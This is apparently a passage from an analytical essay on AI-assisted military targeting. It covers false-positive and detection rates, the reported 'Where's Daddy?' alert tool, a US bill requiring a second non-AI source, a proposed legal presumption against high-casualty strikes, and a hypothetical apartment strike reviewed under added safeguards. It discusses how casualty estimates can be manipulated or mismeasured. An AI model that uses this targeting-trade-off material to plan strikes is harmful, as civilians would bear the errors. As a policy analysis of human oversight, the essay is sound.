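| Full | 500 | 5 | 99% |
| Partial | 800 | 89 | 90% |

The looser setting adds 300 fighters and 84 civilians, so more than one in five of the additional people are civilians, a higher error rate than the overall accuracy of 90 per cent suggests. Whoever chooses the setting makes this trade-off before any officer opens a file.

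The first precaution Wolf identifies is to measure the error rate, because an army that has not done so cannot judge whether further precautions are required. He considers a further precaution feasible, and so legally necessary, when its humanitarian benefit outweighs the military disadvantage. If two in ten people on a list of 1,000 were wrongly included, halving the errors takes 100 civilians off the list. If one in 100 was wrongly included, it takes off only five. The same delay might be compulsory in the first case but hard to justify in the second.

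Wolf uses "rate of false positives" to mean both the share of civilians whom the system wrongly flags and the share of flagged people who are civilians. In a city with 100,000 civilians and 1,000 fighters, a system that wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilians puts 1,000 of them on the list. The list can include at most 1,000 fighters, so at least half the names on it are wrong. A supplier could still truthfully advertise an error rate of 1 per cent.

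Operators check the software's output, and Wolf calls the share of software errors they catch the "detection rate". If operators catch half of the 89 civilians in the table, about 45 stay on the list. Operators can apply a criterion that the software did not use, or look at some of the data and ask "Does this look right?" Wolf expects how well this plausibility test works to depend on the operators' time, training and working hours, and on how understandable the system is. Hidden test files would measure the detection rate directly.

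Stricter settings let more fighters escape. They also achieve little if the measurements are false. If staff counted every man killed in a strike as a fighter, the recorded error rate would fall to almost zero.

Design choices affect the harm to bystanders too. +972 Magazine described software called "Where's Daddy?", which reportedly alerted operators when a target reached his home. Wolf observes that attacking people there would seem to maximise collateral damage. Engineers could instead have the tool alert operators when the target leaves home, although operators would then lose some targets in the street. For the apartment strike, engineers could make the tool withhold any forecast when the resident count predates the last big movement of displaced people.

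A bill in the US House would require the Pentagon, for five years, to verify targets against a second source "not generated exclusively by AI", according to Small Wars Journal. This could stop a strike that rests on a model's mistake alone. It might not have helped at Minab, where the false entry was in a database that people maintained and had failed to update. An analyst's summary of a model's output might also qualify as a second source, because the bill rules out only sources generated "exclusively" by AI. The check depends on whether the second source could contain the same mistake as the first, and both people and machines can repeat an outdated record.

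### A legal limit for AI-assisted strikes

Shereshevsky and Shany suggest a presumption against AI-assisted strikes above a fixed level of civilian harm, which would change the law that commanders must follow. A legal presumption can usually be rebutted, so if the threshold were five deaths and the forecast were nine, the officer would have to show why the dawn assault justified those nine deaths.

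The presumption depends heavily on the estimate. With the pre-war count, the forecast for the apartment strike is three, and the strike passes without special justification. Armies would also have a motive to deny using AI, so the presumption would need reliable logs. If the AI tool counts residents better than the old tables, the presumption also has the awkward effect of applying the stricter rule to the better method.

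An armed group could easily exploit the limit by hiding among civilians, a risk that Shereshevsky acknowledges. If 16 people are at home and a quarter would die, the forecast is four deaths. Bringing in eight more people raises it to six, above the threshold. Publishing a threshold therefore has the same drawback as publishing an exchange rate. A presumption that the army can rebut reduces the incentive to bring in civilians, since the strike may still go ahead. But the easier the presumption is to rebut, the less it protects the people inside, and lawyers could end up rebutting it with the same standard text in every case.

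Requiring a second officer, who has not seen the first one's conclusion, to assess each strike above the threshold is more modest than a near-ban and seems more promising. It would slow down the deadliest strikes without giving an enemy reason to think that any building is safe. It would also need testing, because two officers who read the same bad count will agree for the wrong reason.

### The apartment strike with safeguards

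Suppose the headquarters adopts the measures that seem most useful. The tool's forecast of three deaths starts from the pre-war count of 24 residents. It assumes that half of them, 12 people, would be at home and estimates that the large bomb would kill a quarter of those 12.

- *Before the shift.* Investigators have compared forecasts with death tolls from a random sample of last month's strikes. In districts with displaced families, about three times as many people died as the staff had forecast. The officer reads this in her briefing, so she has a reason to doubt any low figure from this part of the city.
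- *1.10 a.m.* The file opens without the forecast. She writes that the strike should disrupt the dawn assault and that she would refuse if she expected more than five deaths.
- *1.15 a.m.* The screen shows three deaths, the date of the count and a warning that families have moved into the area since. This is the second point at which the estimate comes into question.
- *1.20 a.m.* The tool reports 12 phones in the building, which seems to confirm that 12 people are inside. The procedure requires a source that does not depend on phones or on the old count. An analyst finds a recent report from a local aid group that families there share phones, with about 36 people sleeping in the building. The forecast rises to nine.
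- *1.30 a.m.* Nine is above her limit, so she refuses the large bomb. The screen also lists the smaller one, which has a 60 per cent chance of destroying the room and would probably kill two people.
- *1.40 a.m.* She approves the smaller bomb and writes that she trusts the aid group's report over the phone count, and why she accepts the greater risk of failure. The log keeps the original forecast, the correction and the options she rejected.

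The process takes half an hour, but most of the work that exposed the error happened before she came on duty. It also depended on the aid group reporting the displaced families. Without that report, and if investigators had recorded zero deaths wherever they saw only rubble, the screen would have shown three, the phones would have appeared to confirm it, and she would have approved the large bomb even after a careful review.
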